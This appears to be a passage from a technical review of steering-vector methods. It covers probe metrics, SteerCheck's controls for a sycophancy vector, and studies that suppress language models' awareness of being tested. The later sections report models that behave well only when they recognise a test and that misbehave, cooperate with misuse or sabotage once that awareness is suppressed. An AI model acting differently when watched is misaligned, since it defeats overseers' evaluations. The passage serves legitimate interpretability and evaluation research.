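A probability of 0.8 then gives a completeness of only 0.4. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other probe's probability, divided by the largest possible change. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing gets 0.

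The table shows results for BERT's last layer, at each method's best strength. AlterRep uses the same kind of classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM changes the activation in whatever way most affects a nonlinear probe.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
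| AlterRep | New value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | New value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Setting a new value worked better than removal at every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because "boys" can replace "boy", but English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. Removal may therefore create a divergent representation, and the probes were not trained on such activations. If so, the low completeness scores may partly reflect a failure of the probes.

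The nonlinear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, the grammatical number of the nearer noun. AlterRep's score of 0.72 shows that it disturbed this property, but the scores don't measure effects on the many properties without a probe.

### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

Steering researchers usually compare their vector with random vectors of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that this comparison can be unfair because models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small changes, the KL divergence on neutral prompts is approximately

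KL ≈ ½α²(vᵀFv)

When the steering strength α is small, steering along a direction v changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about ½α²vᵀFv. The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the tested vector and 0.25 for a random one. At a strength of 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.08 for the tested vector but only 0.005 for the random one. The random vector will probably have little effect on anything, so the tested vector will look special. Raising the random vector's strength to 0.8 also gives it a KL divergence of 0.08, which makes the comparison fairer.

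*SteerCheck* therefore sets each direction's strength separately, so that the KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. It chooses these strengths without using the behaviour being tested, so the choice can't favour one direction. The directions are matched only on the chosen prompts and over 16 tokens. Two directions that disturb neutral text equally might still disturb conversations about disputed facts differently.

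The main experiment tested a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers built it in Qwen3-14B as a difference of means and measured how far it shifted the log-odds towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 items. They fixed the tests and thresholds in advance and compared the vector with 320 directions of each of three types:

- Random directions have no connection with the model or the concept.
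- Principal-subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the same pairs of examples as the tested vector, but a coin flip decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

The tested vector shifted the log-odds by 4.23 on average. The p-value for each comparison is (1 + n) / 321, where n is the number of directions that did at least as well as the vector. After adjustment for the three comparisons, each p-value had to be below 0.01.

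| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Principal subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25% |

The vector beat the random and principal-subspace directions but not the sign-randomised ones. It failed narrowly, and would have passed if two directions had done better than it instead of four, or if the threshold had been the more common 0.05.

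*SteerCheck* also required the vector to pass a test on the items it affected worst. The test used the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.5, so the vector made the model more sycophantic by at least 1.5 on seven items. The vector failed this test against all three types of direction, with p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. The researchers don't know how often a truly specific vector would pass, so the failure is weak evidence against the vector.

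Random directions also reduced sycophancy, by 1.12 on average, which is about a quarter of the vector's effect of 4.23 and would have been missed without a control. Reversing the vector changed the score by 3.90 in the opposite direction, whereas general disturbance would have changed it in the same direction both times. Nearly all of the vector's effect, (4.23 + 3.90)/2 or about 4.07, therefore depends on which way it points, so subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 wouldn't isolate the concept's contribution.

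### A control that contains near-copies of the vector

Sign randomisation is meant to preserve everything about how the vector was built except its link with the concept. In practice, it often produces a similar vector. A quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the tested vector (last column of the table), and the four that beat the tested vector had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

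This happens because the coin flips don't remove the direction that the pairs have in common. Suppose each pair's difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along the tested vector. After random reversals, the components along the vector partly cancel, and their average typically has a size of 3/√n for n pairs. The whole average shrinks just as fast, to about 5/√n. The ratio remains 3/5, so the cosine similarity is typically about 0.6 in either direction, however many pairs there are. In general, the typical similarity is approximately

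A = typical component along the vector / typical length of a pair's difference

For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the similarities was 0.58. The researchers made the same calculation for 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Depending on the combination, between 15% and 48% of the sign-randomised directions had similarities of at least 0.5. All the models were related Qwen models, so the figures may differ for other model families.

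Luo and colleagues stress that such overlap doesn't invalidate the statistical test. The p-value is sound if, without the concept, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive example. But failing the test is poor evidence that the concept is irrelevant, because the test compared the vector with directions much like it.

The overlap also allowed a second, unplanned analysis. Across all 960 directions, the researchers compared a direction's effects with its similarity to the tested vector.

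| Average cosine similarity | Share of the tested vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a similarity of only 0.3 had almost three quarters of the effect. Beating random directions is therefore a weak test, because nearly all random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. A vector for a related concept, such as bluntness, could easily have a similarity of 0.3 and might have nearly as much effect. The table pools different types of direction from one layer of one model, so it shows a pattern but doesn't prove that similarity causes the effect.

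### Can any vector pass?

Luo and colleagues also tried vectors that should pass, because a test that every vector fails is useless. One makes a model continue English text in French, which is easy to verify. Another makes the output less toxic and was expected to have a weaker effect. They used 512 items, 999 comparison directions of each type, and a stricter form of sign randomisation that reversed exactly half the pairs in every block of 16.

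The French vector passed the whole test, including the part about the worst-affected items, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detoxification vector failed in Qwen but passed in DeepSeek, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the obvious case (French) from the doubtful one (detoxification).

The passes are also fragile. They assume that each coin flip is fair. When a sensitivity analysis relaxed this assumption to Γ = 1.10, which usually allows odds of up to 1.1 to 1 (about 52:48), all three failed. Even the French vector in Qwen failed, although it had passed by a very wide margin, which suggests that the analysis is extremely cautious.

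### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

None of the three types of comparison direction can rule out every artefact of how a vector was built. In the examples used to build the sycophancy vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes". Sign randomisation can't separate this difference from the difference in sycophancy, because each coin flip reverses both.

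A better test uses a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. *SteerCheck* uses 64 facts with two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should improve its answers when the user is wrong, and so will one that makes it contradict people. When the user is right, the contradicting vector will worsen the model's answers, while the truthful one should not.

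The experiment covered two models, each with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. The exception was Qwen when it scored complete answer choices, but there the share of correct choices when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

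The results differed when people rated the models' written replies. In DeepSeek, the vector raised by 17 percentage points the share of replies that stated the correct fact to a mistaken user, without a noticeable loss when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and could easily be due to chance. Evidence that a vector promotes truthfulness in one kind of output therefore doesn't guarantee that it does so in another.

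### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

AI companies test their models in staged scenarios, for example by giving a model the chance to delete incriminating files. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers can check for this by using a steering vector to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. The conclusion depends on whether the vector represents being tested.

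Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that steering vectors can change how often a model shows awareness of being tested. On harmful requests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B showed this awareness 22.9% of the time. Steering one way reduced this to zero, and steering the other way raised it to 54.7%. But these results don't show that test awareness causes any change in safety that accompanies the steering.

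Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a controlled experiment. In 100 staged scenarios, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

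All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most rates were between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. Ten random SAE features reduced these mentions less and never caused misbehaviour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

The control makes general disturbance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. If a quarter of all SAE features caused misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. This is a practical concern because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE features vary greatly in how much they weaken refusal. Anthropic also matched the random features to the other SAE features by length, not by KL divergence, and didn't match them to the four prompt-based vectors.

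The results also varied between tests. Suppression led to misbehaviour in at most a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none in a test about financial crimes. The method therefore supports a claim about some scenarios, but not about the model's good behaviour in general.

Anthropic also looked for evidence without steering. Across 1,000 ordinary replies from an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown more active on such tests during training predicted which replies would be misaligned slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test. The model produced these activations without intervention, so a hidden pathway can't explain the result. But this weak correlation doesn't show that the features caused the misalignment.

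In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a better control. It compared three vectors related to test awareness with vectors built in the same way from unrelated sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". This control also tests whether any vector built from contrasting sentences would have the same effect. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in an early version of the model, while the control vectors had smaller or no significant effects.

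Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This pattern could arise because the model is more careful when it recognises a test or because the vector directly weakens refusal, and sentences about trains can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Test awareness or refusal?

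Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that its vectors might combine test awareness with good behaviour. It considered this less likely because the prompts it used didn't mention good or bad conduct. This is only partly reassuring, since a difference of means can also pick up unintended differences.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in QwQ-32B. They identified the MLP neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where the model mentions being tested and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held these neurons at their average value for the other sentences. As a control, they did the same to random neurons, with equal numbers in each layer.

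Across several models and tests, holding 5,000 of the selected neurons constant cut the share of replies that mentioned a test from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%, while holding random neurons constant had little effect. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell. Even on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test to begin with, holding 30,000 selected neurons constant reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. The drop in refusals therefore can't be explained entirely by the model no longer mentioning tests.

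The random control gave weaker evidence of a specific effect on awareness that the model doesn't put into words. The researchers measured this awareness with a probe trained to distinguish texts about testing from texts about ordinary use. Before the model began to reason, intervening on the selected neurons lowered the probe's reading by 1.98, and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the apparent drop in this awareness could therefore come from general disturbance.

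To separate awareness from refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but left the MLP's output along the refusal direction unchanged. Mentions of tests stayed rare, and part of the refusal returned. If refusal falls from 60% to 50% under the plain intervention but only to 55% under the modified one, the refusal component accounts for half of the drop. In the real experiment they divided the drop as follows:

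| Source of the fall in refusal | Share |
|---|---|
| Removing text about being tested | 4–10% |
| Changing the output along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Silent awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The share for the text is so small that it could be zero. The last share is an upper limit for silent awareness, because it includes every other change that the intervention caused.

The experiment shows that the same neurons affect both refusal and talk of tests, but two explanations fit this result. The neurons might become active when the model recognises a test and then push it towards refusal, in which case their output along the refusal direction is how awareness causes refusal. Or they might respond to danger in general, which makes both refusal and talk of tests more likely. Because the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, it doesn't establish that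 about half of the effect is unrelated to test awareness.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided much of this ambiguity by choosing a behaviour with no natural link to testing. They trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during tests than in ordinary use. Steering with a vector built from the original model, before this training, made the trained model behave during tests as it would in ordinary use.

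The vector was made before the training, so it can't contain the new habit. Most plausibly, it changed the model's representation of whether it was being tested, which the model had learned to connect with type hints. This is stronger evidence for attribution than a comparison with random directions. But the researchers created that connection themselves, so the result shows that such a vector can work through test awareness but doesn't show that awareness explains the good behaviour of other models.

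Prompts provide another check, because they change what the model is told without changing its activations directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when it appears to recognise a test. Telling the model that it was not in a test almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in ordinary use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model in ordinary use can still be under evaluation. A researcher might treat these two descriptions as equivalent, but a vector built from one may not represent the other.
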